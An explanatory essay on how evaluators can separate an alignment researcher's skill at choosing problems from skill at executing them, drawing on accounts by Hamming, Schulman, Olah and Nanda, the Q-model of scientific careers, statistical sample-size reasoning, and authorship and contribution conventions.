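# Telling good problem choice from good execution in an alignment researcher's record

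## Two skills behind one research record

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to find out when they do not. Researchers train and test models, examine their inner workings, write theory, and design ways to supervise systems that may come to know more than their supervisors.

An alignment researcher's record consists of finished papers, software, datasets and long posts on research forums. Each of these takes two kinds of work. *Problem choice* is deciding which question deserves months of effort, and it includes the later decision to drop an unpromising one. *Execution* is settling the details of the design, writing the code, running the experiments, analysing the results and writing them up. One person may do both, but often a mentor, employer or funder supplies the question and a more junior researcher carries it out. A question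 supplied this way is an *assigned problem*, while a *self-chosen problem* is one the researcher picked with real alternatives open.

Researchers also use *research taste* to mean judgment in open-ended research decisions. Some apply the term only to choosing problems, while others apply it to every such decision in a project.

The distinction between choosing problems well and executing well matters most when a researcher is about to change roles. A laboratory with a full list of planned experiments needs someone to carry them out well. A funder who gives a researcher two years of salary and no instructions is relying on the researcher to choose good problems, and a long list of good papers on assigned problems is weak evidence of that skill.

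### Three levels of responsibility

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how work at the company changes as employees gain experience. At first they carry out a task that someone else specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, for instance what a team should build next quarter.

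Alignment work has the same levels. A new team member might run an existing test for deceptive behaviour on three more models. A more experienced one might have to devise a method for finding out whether models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Someone more senior decided that the team should spend the year on that question. Execution covers the first two levels, and problem choice covers the third.

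Most of the confusion arises at the middle level, where a researcher makes many consequential decisions (which models, which measure, which control condition) but someone else chose the question. The resulting paper can look like independent work. The distinction between choosing a question and being assigned one is also a matter of degree. "Work on interpretability" is hardly an assignment, since it leaves nearly everything that matters open, while "explain this odd result from last month" leaves much less to choose.

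An Anthropic project, whose results were published in April 2026, separates the two skills unusually clearly. A group of AI agents worked on a known safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance had a floor, the weak supervisor's own level, and a ceiling, the strong model's level after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but within its limits the result was strong. It is evidence only of the agents' execution, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A human researcher who got the same result in the agents' position would have an impressive paper but no evidence of skill at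 choosing problems.

### Why finished results mix the two

Suppose researcher A picks problems worth 10 units each, on the evaluator's scale of value, and completes 30 percent of them. Researcher B works on problems assigned by a supervisor, worth 5 units each, and completes 60 percent. Both produce an average of 3 units per project started, but they would do very differently in other jobs.

| Arrangement | A's average | B's average |
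|---|---|---|
| So far: A chooses, B's supervisor assigns problems worth 5 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| An employer assigns both of them problems worth 8 | 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 | 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 |
| Both choose freely, and B's own picks are worth 3 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |

B is worth twice as much as A on assigned problems, but A is worth two thirds more than B when each chooses freely. The last row depends on the worth of B's own picks, which B's record doesn't show because B has never had to pick. Only someone who knows which skill each researcher has would think to let A choose the problems and B carry them out. If B's completion rate holds up on A's problems, which may be harder, the pair gets 10 × 0.6 = 6 per project.

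Looking at the separate papers instead of the total helps a little. A gets three papers worth 10 each from ten projects, and B gets six worth 5 each, so their lists look different. But abandoned projects seldom appear on a CV, so A's three papers look the same whether A began three projects or ten. And the value of B's papers partly reflects the judgment of B's supervisor.

Real projects involve more than two factors. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley tried to explain why a few scientists in any laboratory publish many times as much as their colleagues. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, highlights one of his explanations. To publish a paper, a scientist must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and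 persist through the journal's demands for changes. If each of these has its own probability of success, output depends on the product of all eight, and someone 50 percent better than average at every one publishes about 26 times as much as the average (1.5 to the eighth power). Someone who is hopeless at any one of them publishes almost nothing.

Only the first of Shockley's hurdles is clearly problem choice. A reader of the post proposed another problem-choice hurdle between the third and the fourth, which is recognizing that a promising line will not produce results in reasonable time and dropping it. A researcher with a good supervisor can skip both and still publish many papers by clearing the rest. However, Shockley's hurdles are a conjecture about what causes the lopsided distribution. Other mechanisms produce the same distribution, such as early success attracting the resources for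 later success.

A young scientist's results depend partly on the people they work with. According to *Birth of prominent scientists* (2018), scientists who began publishing alongside a highly productive researcher were about 2.5 times as likely to become highly productive themselves, and early collaboration with a highly productive group had almost the same effect. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018) found that trainees did better when their mentors had already produced many independent researchers. These are correlations, and part of the effect is probably selection, since sought-after mentors can choose the most promising students. Part of it may well be that good mentors hand out good problems, in which case a student's early papers reflect the mentor's problem choice rather than the student's.

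Computing power has only a weak relation to citations, at least among published papers. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and recorded the graphics processors (GPUs) each one reported. They calculated hardware capability directly for the 5,360 papers that gave both the model and number of GPUs. Ten times the capability went with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank among papers of the same topic and year, and capability explained almost none of the remaining variation. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84 to 90 percent of the reported capability and received 27 to 32 percent of the citations.

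Those figures also have a selection effect, since they leave out projects that never became papers because nobody could afford to run them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) similarly found that, for work on large general-purpose models, access to compute does not guarantee impact but gives an advantage where large experiments are feasible. Compute may therefore affect a researcher's record mainly by determining which problems they could work on. A student may have studied small models because they seemed the best place to look, or because the student had only one GPU.

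### The Q-model and its critics

Luck also affects a research record, and Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to measure it in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They reconstructed the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by the citations it had gathered ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence of their papers, so its timing looks random. But physicists whose other papers were cited more also tended to have more highly cited best papers, and this relation was much stronger than it would be if every scientist's citations were drawn from the same distribution.

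So Sinatra and colleagues proposed what they call the Q-model. Each scientist *i* takes up a project of random potential *p* and multiplies it by a personal factor *Q*, which stays constant through the career:

impact of a paper = *Q*ᵢ × *p*

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variation in impact splits into two parts. For the physicists, the variance of log *p* was 0.93 and that of log *Q* was 0.21, so luck made up about 82 percent of the variation between individual papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. Luck's share was lower in these careers but still more than half in every case, including 52 percent in theoretical computer science.

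*Q* combines skill at problem choice with skill at execution, although at first *p* may look like the former and *Q* the latter. Sinatra and colleagues assume that all scientists draw the potential of their projects from the same distribution, so within the model nobody is better than anybody else at choosing. If some people are better, log impact can be written as *C* + *E* + luck, where *C* is a researcher's lasting advantage in problem choice and *E* the lasting advantage in execution. The estimate of log *Q* is the average of the log citations of a person's papers, minus a constant that is the same for everyone. Over many papers the luck averages out, leaving *C* + *E*. A researcher with *C* = 0.5 and *E* = 0 therefore has the same *Q* as one with *C* = 0 and *E* = 0.5. More citation data would not help distinguish them, because only the sum of *C* and *E* affects citations.

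Sinatra and colleagues report that *p* and *Q* are uncorrelated, but this does not show that the best scientists choose problems no better than the rest. Any lasting skill at choosing raises a scientist's average and so becomes part of *Q*, while *p* is the remaining variation from one paper to the next.

It is also unclear whether *Q* reflects skill of any kind. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much it depends on education, institution or field, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected such things. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) argues that if *Q* measures an ability at all, it is closer to marketing. Janosov and colleagues measured a book's success by its number of reader ratings, which had almost no correlation (0.02) with how high the ratings were. For films, the correlation with critics' scores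 was 0.15. For scientists, Simkin estimated from the published graphs that the physics sample contained about 25 Nobel laureates and that five of them were among the 25 physicists with the highest *Q*, which gives a correlation of 0.19.

The Nobel figure is weaker evidence against *Q* than it sounds. A random draw of 25 names from some 2,900 would contain a laureate about one time in five, so five laureates is more than 20 times the chance rate. Simkin also concedes that *Q* predicts the prize better than the usual citation measures do. The evidence on books and films is stronger, but it concerns entertainment. The remaining point is that citations measure attention, and a person can be reliably good at getting attention.

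A different line of criticism does without personal differences altogether. In Simkin's *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), an improved version of an older model, in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy further references from those papers' lists, could also account for the fact that some people have many highly cited papers. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, then proved something more general. For the Q-model they constructed a twin in which all scientists start out identical and each paper's expected impact depends on how the earlier ones fared. After *n* papers the expected log impact of the next one is

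(*c* × *a* + sum of the log impacts so far) / (*n* + *c*)

where *a* is the average for the field and *c* is the variance of luck divided by the variance of log *Q*. Early luck feeds on itself, and some careers pull away for good. The twin generates exactly the same distribution of careers as the Q-model, so no statistical test on citation histories can tell which of the two produced them.

Independent evidence suggests that such feedback is real. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a study of a European grant competition in which applicants who scored just above the funding line won about twice as much in later competitions as those who scored just below it. They also tested the assumption of a constant *Q* by shuffling the order of each physicist's papers 10,000 times. In the real careers, papers above and below the person's median came in longer streaks than in any of the shuffled versions,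 which should not happen if only a fixed factor and independent luck are involved. They point out that a personal factor that changes over time could also produce the streaks.

In the most recent test, *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured each contribution to a public code repository by how many other software packages came to depend on it. They then checked whether a person's works were less similar in impact the further apart they were in the career. Similarity that persists at any distance suggests something lasting about the person, rather than momentum, which would fade. The lasting part accounted for about a fifth of the persistence, and Ibrahim and Zaki interpret it as a mixture of skill, visibility and position on the platform, not as ability alone. Contributing to code packages differs from writing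 papers, but it is close to what many alignment engineers do, and employers read these histories as evidence of skill.

The dispute hardly matters to an employer who only wants to forecast the citations of a person's next paper, with the person's circumstances unchanged, because the Q-model and its twin give the same forecast. With the physicists' variances, *c* is about 4.4, so after five papers the forecast should put a little over half the weight on the person's own average and the rest on the field's. The dispute matters a great deal if the person is about to leave a famous group or start choosing problems alone, because momentum that came from the old position may not carry over as a skill would. Neither model separates out how much of a person's *Q* came from the supervisor's problem choice.

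### How many projects it takes

Even if an evaluator can value each project fairly and knows which problems the researcher chose, luck still limits what can be learned. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1 per project, and good choosers gain 0.5 more per project on average than ordinary ones. The average of *n* projects then has a standard error of 1/√*n*. By a common rule of thumb, an effect should be at least two standard errors in size before anyone takes it seriously. Setting 0.5 = 2/√*n* gives √*n* = 4, so the evaluator would need at least 16 self-chosen projects.

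The numbers are invented but plausible. Among the physicists in the Q-model, the standard deviation of luck was 0.96 in logarithmic units, and that of the personal factor, *Q*, was 0.46. By the same rule, it takes about 18 papers to recognise a physicist whose *Q* is one standard deviation above the average. This fits with Sinatra and colleagues' finding that the error in *Q* falls below 10 percent only after about 20 papers. *Q* includes everything lasting about a scientist, so if problem choice contributes only part of it, the gain to detect is smaller. The number of projects needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain of 0.25 needs 64 projects.

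Sixteen projects is also an optimistic estimate for other reasons. With 16, about half of all good choosers would still fall short of the two-standard-error line through bad luck, and catching four out of five of them takes about 32. Comparing two candidates with each other, instead of one candidate with a known average, takes 32 projects from each. The calculation also treats every project as an independent draw. Projects within one research agenda tend to succeed or fail together, so ten papers on a single agenda may amount to two or three draws.

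Few people have 16 self-chosen projects. At two a year, that takes eight years, and researchers usually spend their early years on assigned problems. An applicant with a dozen papers may have chosen the problem in four of them. The evaluator first has to find out which four, since contribution statements, which list what each author did, may not cover who chose the problem.

Four projects still provide some evidence of how well an applicant chooses problems. Suppose half of all applicants are good choosers in the sense above, and one applicant's four self-chosen projects have a mean exactly 0.5 above the ordinary average. The probability that this applicant is a good chooser rises from 50 to about 62 percent. With 16 projects and the same mean, it would rise to 88 percent.

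An evaluator who can learn what the researcher knew at the time can get a firmer answer without more projects, by judging each choice on that knowledge instead of on how the project turned out. The number of projects needed depends on the ratio of luck to gain, and much of the luck enters after the choice, when the experiment works or fails, or a rival group publishes first. Judging the choice this way excludes much of that noise. If it halves the standard deviation to 0.5, four projects give as firm an answer as 16 did before.

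## How researchers describe the difference

To judge a choice of problem by what the researcher knew at the time, an evaluator first has to settle which decisions count as part of that choice. Experienced researchers who have written about their work mostly agree that choosing a problem matters at least as much as technical skill, but they disagree about where choosing ends and execution begins.

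### Where the line falls

The best-known account is Richard Hamming's *You and Your Research* (2008), a transcript of a 1986 talk. Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, wondered why so many of his good friends there had achieved less than he had, though they worked as hard or harder. A large part of his answer was that they worked on the wrong problems. He thought average scientists spend almost all their time on problems they themselves don't expect to be important.

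Hamming called a problem important only if someone had a "reasonable attack" on it. He therefore excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, though solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He said that great scientists keep ten to twenty problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when they find one. Choosing well by this standard takes knowledge of methods as well as a sense of what matters. Preventing deception by every future AI system would matter a great deal, but Hamming would not have called it an important problem until someone had a way to begin, such as a small model in which to study one kind of deception.

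Hamming's example also shows that an assigned job can leave room for choice. The military had given him a calculation, which he was doing on an early digital computer with a crude method that worked. Then he realised that the work mattered because it could demonstrate, for the first time and beyond question, that a digital machine could beat the best analog computers at the kind of problem they were built for. He devised a more elegant method, which gave the same results and was known by his name for years.

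John Schulman's *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), originally written for trainees at OpenAI, ranks the ability to choose the right problems above raw technical skill. Schulman writes that ideas are easy to come by and that there is no shame in working on someone else's. He thinks the skill is in choosing which ideas to work on and executing them well. By this standard, a student who picks the best of five projects offered by an adviser has shown good problem choice without proposing any of them.

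Schulman distinguishes two ways of deciding what to work on. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper on how to do X and thinks of a way to do it better. In goal-driven research, someone sets out to make X work for the first time and solves whatever problems stand in the way. He recommends goal-driven research to most people, because idea-driven researchers read the same papers, get similar ideas and risk being beaten to publication.

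A researcher who improves a published method has picked that method out of many, so idea-driven work involves problem choice even though it follows others' lead and can look like mere execution. A researcher with an ambitious goal, meanwhile, may have received it from someone else. In the first half of Schulman's doctorate, his adviser set the laboratory's goal of getting robots to handle things like rope and cloth. Schulman decided to start with tying knots and to have the robot learn from human demonstrations. His most influential result from this period came from a subproblem he met along the way. In the second half he picked his own goal, a simulated humanoid that learns to run. When another group's success with Atari games drew many researchers to a technique called Q-learning, he had already tried it and judged it unsuitable for his goal. He stayed with a different family of methods,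 which led to his best-known work.

Jason Wei, a research scientist who works on language models, divides research into four skills in *Practicing AI research*: conceiving and selecting an idea, designing and executing experiments, writing the paper, and maximizing its impact. He calls only the first research taste. He writes that a narrow topic with little headroom limits a project's impact however well the researcher executes it, and that messy execution can ruin a brilliant idea. The fourth skill covers talks, blog posts, released code and social media promotion, which can raise a paper's citations without improving the question or the experiments. Wei also admits that he aimed too hard at conference acceptances, which led to some incremental papers in 2021. Acceptances gained this way are mainly evidence of execution.

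*Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a rough note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, defines taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses the term much more broadly in *My Research Process* (2025). He says taste guides every open-ended decision in a project, including choosing the problem, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that cleanly separates two hypotheses, and finding the one claim in a messy set of results that readers should remember. He prefers the broad definition because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so getting better at one of these decisions often helps with the others.

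| Account | What choosing or "taste" includes | What stands apart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | Picking important problems that someone can attack, and recasting assigned ones | Brains, drive and presentation |
| Schulman | Deciding which idea or goal to pursue, whoever proposed it | Technical skill and follow-through |
| Wei | Conceiving and selecting a topic | Experiments, writing and promotion |
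| Olah | Choosing good problems | Hands-on knowledge, which taste requires |
| Nanda | Every open-ended decision, from the problem to the write-up | Decisions with an obvious right answer |

Suppose a supervisor asks a researcher to check whether ten models behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested. After three models, the researcher notices an odd pattern in one of them and investigates it for a month instead of testing the other seven. Under Wei's division, this decision is probably part of the experiments, because the topic was already settled. Nanda would call it taste. Hamming might call it the most important decision in the project if the pattern turned out to be more worth studying than the original question.

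An earlier post in Nanda's series, *How I Think About My Research Process*, distinguishes strategic from tactical decisions. Strategic decisions concern the overall direction and when to give up or change course, while tactical ones concern what to do next and how to prioritise. Strategic taste is then much the same as problem choice, and tactical taste is part of execution. In the example, the researcher's decision to spend an afternoon on the odd pattern was tactical, and the decision to let it replace the original question was strategic. A colleague who praises someone's "great research taste" could mean taste in either kind of decision.

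The accounts also differ on when to drop a problem. Schulman thinks researchers more often switch too soon than too late, and that anyone who looks back on a string of half-finished projects should work on follow-through. Olah warns of the opposite, that many researchers start on a problem through circumstance and then find it hard to move on. He suggests taking a week or two every year or two to ask what one would work on if starting afresh. The warnings are compatible, since Schulman is talking about ideas abandoned within months for newer ones and Olah about directions followed for years. But an abandoned project is hard to interpret without knowing why the researcher left it.

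### Why problem choice is slow to learn

According to Nanda, judgment improves through feedback, and feedback on problem choice arrives slowly. A researcher often learns within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it takes months, and sometimes years, to learn whether the problem was worth choosing.

A researcher who gets one experimental result each working day and finishes two projects a year sees about 1,250 results in five years, but only 10 project outcomes by which to judge their choice of problems. Those outcomes are also harder to interpret, because a project can fail through a bad choice, poor execution or bad luck. Nanda advises researchers to ask which it was each time. An outside evaluator has the same difficulty, and would need about 16 projects the researcher had chosen to recognise a good chooser from results alone. It is normal for someone several years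 into a career to have good tactical taste and largely untested strategic taste.

Confidence is a poor guide while a researcher's intuitions are still developing. Nanda says that people generally become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions are correct, and that he often mentors people who start out much too attached to flawed ideas.

Olah's five exercises are attempts to get more feedback without spending months on each idea. In one, a researcher lists ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any ratings they still disagree on after reflection. In another, researchers watch for other people's papers on ideas they themselves once had, and compare the results with what they expected. The other three are interviewing colleagues about how they pick problems, reading the history of science, and asking where one's own research community may have poor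 taste.

A mentor's rating is easy to get, but it measures agreement with the mentor. Olah quotes another researcher, Christian Szegedy, as saying that he made most of his errors by listening to criticism from respected mentors and did most of his best work on ideas that everybody initially dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose dismissed ideas were bad are seldom quoted. He also suspects that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own research agenda from the start.

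Skill at choosing problems develops late, so experienced researchers usually tell beginners to borrow problems. Wei thinks it is reasonable for beginners to ask experienced researchers what excites them and work on that. Nanda expects them to rely heavily on mentors or established directions, and to focus first on skills with faster feedback, such as coding and running experiments. Hamming concedes that beginners may have no control over what they work on. A young researcher who follows this advice will have a record of mostly assigned problems, so a lack of self-chosen ones is not a sign of poor judgment.

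### Research leads and research contributors

Many alignment organisations build the distinction into their jobs. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) describes two main roles, in a passage taken almost entirely from a career FAQ by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Organisations expect a *research lead* to add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and a *research contributor* mainly by executing projects quickly.

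Leads and contributors need similar skills, but to different degrees. In empirical work, a lead needs strong research taste, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, and moderate programming skill. A contributor needs strong programming skill and moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment. Rogers-Smith and Shah say that nobody can fully separate the two activities. Leads still need some skill in execution, and contributors need some skill in "choosing how to move forward on a project". That phrase describes tactical taste, so a contributor may have a lot of taste in Nanda's sense without ever having chosen a problem.

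Theoretical work is harder to divide between leads and contributors. Shah's FAQ, as adapted by Rogers-Smith, calls theoretical contributor roles "pretty rare" and mentions only one organisation known to have them in May 2022. One likely reason is that the lead of an empirical project can hand over a lot of work, such as building a dataset or running a training job, whereas much of the work in theory is finding the right way to state the question. Theoretical leads also need especially good judgment, according to the guide, because they get so little feedback from reality.

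*AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, uses the same division. It suggests that strong software engineers could apply for empirical contributor roles right away, and that admission to a top-ten doctoral programme in machine learning would put someone on track to become a lead. A doctorate is weak evidence of problem choice, though. Shah says most leads have one because doctorates teach research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere, but he could also name ten people without doctorates who were clearly worth funding as leads in April 2022. Rogers-Smith advises people seeking research experience before a doctorate to work on a topic their supervisor finds interesting, because those who pursue their own ideas at that stage usually get little mentorship.

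### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS, a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, uses a different classification. In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues (the first name is a pseudonym) published a report for the programme based on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted research talent into three types:

- *Connectors* link empirical work with theory, and use original, high-level models of the subject to decide between research agendas and experiments.
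- *Iterators* are strong experimenters who set up fast feedback loops and revise their plans as results come in.
- *Amplifiers* know enough to be useful as researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

Yams and colleagues' descriptions of Connectors and Iterators do not divide researchers into those who choose problems and those who execute. Early in their careers, Iterators may work on something simply because they have heard it is useful. Later they become more discerning, and they can develop "robust research taste" through experiments and conversation with others in the field. Most Connectors have the technical knowledge to design and run experiments.

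The Connector type also describes how someone chooses problems, not how well they choose them. One interviewee complained that there are many "idea guys" whose ideas are not very good. An inexperienced Connector with an elaborate theory of AI risk may pick worse problems than an experienced Iterator who follows up surprising results. Amplifiers don't fit under either problem choice or execution, because they seldom generate research ideas and much of their work is helping other people execute, often as the deputy of someone with stronger research taste.

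Another difficulty is that the Iterator type may cover jobs that require very different amounts of strategic judgment. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that the report understated the importance of research engineers, without whom one of the team's main papers would have been impossible. One of the report's contributors replied that research engineers are close to the Iterator type. The type would then include both a person who builds the software for an enormous training run and a person whose intuition determines the next ten experiments.

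The writers acknowledge that few people fit just one type and that abilities converge with experience. Their conclusions summarise anonymous opinions, which readers cannot trace to individual interviewees. The report is still useful on how to recognise each type. The writers thought that CVs and coding tests identify strong Iterators fairly well. For Connectors, the most widely accepted method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks.

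### Whether the distinction is artificial

Asking which of the two skills a researcher has may be pointless if they are so intertwined, and the accounts above contain two good arguments for that view.

Olah and Nanda both suggest that people learn to choose problems by executing. Olah says that nobody can have research taste "in a vacuum". He says people who try to pick the perfect problem before starting work tend to get stuck, and he recommends that they help with someone else's project. Nanda likewise recommends starting with the skills that are quicker to learn, because they provide a base for the slower ones. On this view, someone who has executed well for years has also been learning to choose problems.

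The other argument is that a good choice depends on what the chooser can execute. Hamming counts a problem as important only if there is a way to attack it. Schulman chose his family of methods partly because it let him use his strength in optimization, so the same choice might have been a mistake for a student with other strengths. If a problem can be a good or bad choice only for a particular person, problem choice seems to be partly a measure of execution.

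Both arguments are right about how the skills develop and how researchers use them, but a person can still be better at one than the other. Most people learn to write by reading, yet not every great reader writes well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Two rules for good research taste* similarly describes taste as "entangled with, but distinct from" the practical knowledge of how to run projects and write papers.

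Garriga-Alonso's own career illustrates the difference. As a young researcher he spent years on Bayesian machine learning, which puts probabilities on a model's possible settings instead of choosing one. He learned nearly all of its techniques and drafted a paper on a new method that was faster and more precise than the usual ones for a narrow task. Then he concluded that the approach would never work well for his purposes. He had become good at executing work in a direction he now considers a mistake. But the same story also supports the objection, since he learned in those years to distrust attractive mathematics that lacks experimental results.

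Hamming describes colleagues who worked hard on poorly chosen problems and one who had a good problem but needed help with the execution. Those who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short run, but ten years later they seemed to be working on "slightly the wrong thing". He admits that he couldn't tell whether the closed door was a cause or only a symptom. He also recalls Bill Pfann, who came to him with a vague idea for a technique called zone melting. Pfann knew little mathematics and had some trouble explaining himself, but Hamming thought the problem was interesting and showed him how to compute his own answers. Pfann went on to win all the prizes in the field.

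These are recollections, picked because they make a point, and they only show that mismatches occur. How common mismatches are depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated, which none of these writers measured. If both skills follow bell curves with correlation *r*, the share of above-average executors who are below average at problem choice is

arccos(*r*) / π

The share is one third at a correlation of 0.5 and still about a quarter at a strong correlation of 0.7. An employer who assumed that every researcher who executes well also chooses problems well would often be wrong.

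If the objection is right that the two skills develop together, outstanding execution is also some evidence of good problem choice. At a correlation of 0.7, someone two standard deviations above average in execution would be expected to be 1.4 above average in problem choice, and would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of being below average. The correlation is probably weaker among people who work at a selective laboratory. If the laboratory hires on overall output, people who are weak in one skill get in only if they are unusually strong in the other.

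A good problem for one researcher can be a bad one for another, so an evaluator should compare a researcher's choice with the other problems that person could have tackled, given their skills, collaborators and equipment at the time. A researcher who moves from a large laboratory to independent work has to choose from a different set of problems, so good choices made with a team of engineers are weaker evidence of how that person will choose alone.

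### What job titles reveal

DeepMind's job titles came closest to matching the division between leads and contributors. In 2022, according to Rogers-Smith's guide, the company had "Research Scientists" and "Research Engineers", and required a doctorate only for the scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic called both groups "Member of Technical Staff", so an outsider can't tell from the title whether someone chooses problems.

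Anthropic's *Join the team*, a recruitment page, said that large models had removed the old boundary between engineering and research. Engineers were authors on all the company's papers, and often first authors. But the page also described the candidates Anthropic interviewed as "strongly bimodal" in their engineering and research experience, so two fairly distinct groups were entering under one title. The company had adapted its interviews to account for this. A later page, Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, still asks people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, and promises them as much input into the company's direction as anyone else.

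Job titles are also hard to compare between companies. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) examined job descriptions and public accounts of work at six large AI employers and found that the duties overlap heavily. One person hired as a research scientist at Meta had a standard software engineering interview and expected mainly to write backend software and tools. At Amazon, an "applied scientist" both invents models and brings them into production. Advertisements and anecdotes are better evidence of what employers ask for than of who chooses the problems, but they are enough to show that the title "scientist" does not reliably identify someone who chooses problems.

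Where a company uses separate titles, they show what it expected of each person. DeepMind let both scientists and engineers lead projects if they could convince their manager and collaborators that the work was worth pursuing, but it explicitly expected only scientists to do this. A research engineer who led a project there had persuaded colleagues to back it even though the job didn't require it, which is better evidence of problem choice than the title of research scientist alone.

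## Finding out who chose the problem

A job title covers years of work, but someone chooses a problem for each project. The first step in an assessment is therefore to label each project in the record by who chose its problem.

### Four labels

Two of the four labels are *assigned* and *self-chosen*. The other two cover the cases in between:

- *Picked from a list*: someone else drew up several questions and the researcher took one.
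- *Negotiated*: the researcher and a mentor arrived at the question together, through proposals, objections and revisions.

An assigned project is evidence only of how well a researcher executes. If the researcher chose the project, it is also evidence of how well they choose problems, which may count against them.

It is easy to give a student too much credit for choosing a good project from a good mentor's list. Suppose a beginner's own ideas are typically worth 3 units, and a mentor offers five projects worth 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9. A student who picks at random gets 8 on average, and a student with perfect judgment gets 9. The mentor's list adds 5 units to what the beginner would typically get alone, and the student's judgment adds at most 1 more, so a good result is mostly evidence about the mentor. Skill at choosing is also harder to detect when the projects on the list are close in value,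 because it makes less difference to the result.

A student's pick from a list of projects is more informative if the evaluator can see the whole list. Suppose good choosers take the best of five projects 40 percent of the time, and everyone else takes it 20 percent of the time, as they would by chance. If the evaluator starts with a 50 percent probability that a student is a good chooser, learning that the student took the best project raises it to 67 percent. But the evaluator has to know which project was best, and whether the student had first pick or took what other students had left.

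Negotiated projects vary the most in who chose the problem. One student may bring a question that the mentor trims to a feasible size, while another brings a vague interest in deception and leaves the first meeting with a question the mentor has had in mind for a year. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs to know what the question was at first and who changed it. A mentor's veto also hides bad choices, so a student whose mentor rejected three proposals and accepted the fourth has a record of one good problem.

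Some projects need two labels. In the earlier example, the researcher dropped the ten-model test to study an odd pattern, so the start of the project was assigned and the continuation was self-chosen. Other projects will have to stay unlabelled, which is better than guessing from the co-authors' prestige.

### Author order

Author order is easy to check. In computer science the first author is usually the main contributor and the last author the senior supervisor, while economists usually list names alphabetically.

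*Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025) studied what first and last authors contribute without relying on authors' accounts. Many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and define shorthand commands that they reuse from paper to paper. Pei and colleagues collected 1.6 million source files and matched the commands in each paper to authors who had used them before. In the 411,808 papers they analysed by section, first authors' work leaned towards methods, experiments and results, and last authors' work towards the introduction and discussion.

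This fits the common picture of a senior author who supplies the question and a junior one who carries out the work, but it is weak evidence about any single paper. The analysis compares the sections each author worked on with that author's own total, so a last author who wrote only two paragraphs of the introduction counts as leaning conceptual, even if the first author wrote the rest of it. The method can also miss the work of students on their first paper, because they have no earlier commands to match. And someone who writes an introduction may not have chosen the problem.

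Being listed last on a paper is only a moderately reliable sign of having chosen the problem. *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine* reports a survey in which 61 percent of respondents gave the last place to the person who provided the concept, supervised the work and took responsibility for it. About 4 percent gave it to the most senior member of the group, who had not contributed. *Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing* warns that readers can also give the senior author too much credit when nothing indicates who did what. A student who brought their own question to a famous laboratory then seems to have carried out the laboratory's idea.

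### What the CRediT categories cover

The most popular format for contribution statements is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which grew out of a 2012 workshop led by Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust. It has 14 roles, and an author can hold several. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) cites a count in which 22.5 percent of 2024 publications with available full text used CRediT. Contribution statements remain uncommon in the two branches of computer science it studied, data visualization and human-computer interaction (HCI). Some alignment papers have free-form statements, which can be more detailed than CRediT allows.

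The CRediT role closest to problem choice is *Conceptualization*, defined as "Ideas; formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims." The person who proposed the question can claim this role, and so can someone who joined a month later and adjusted the aims. No CRediT role covers choosing one question over another or deciding to drop one.

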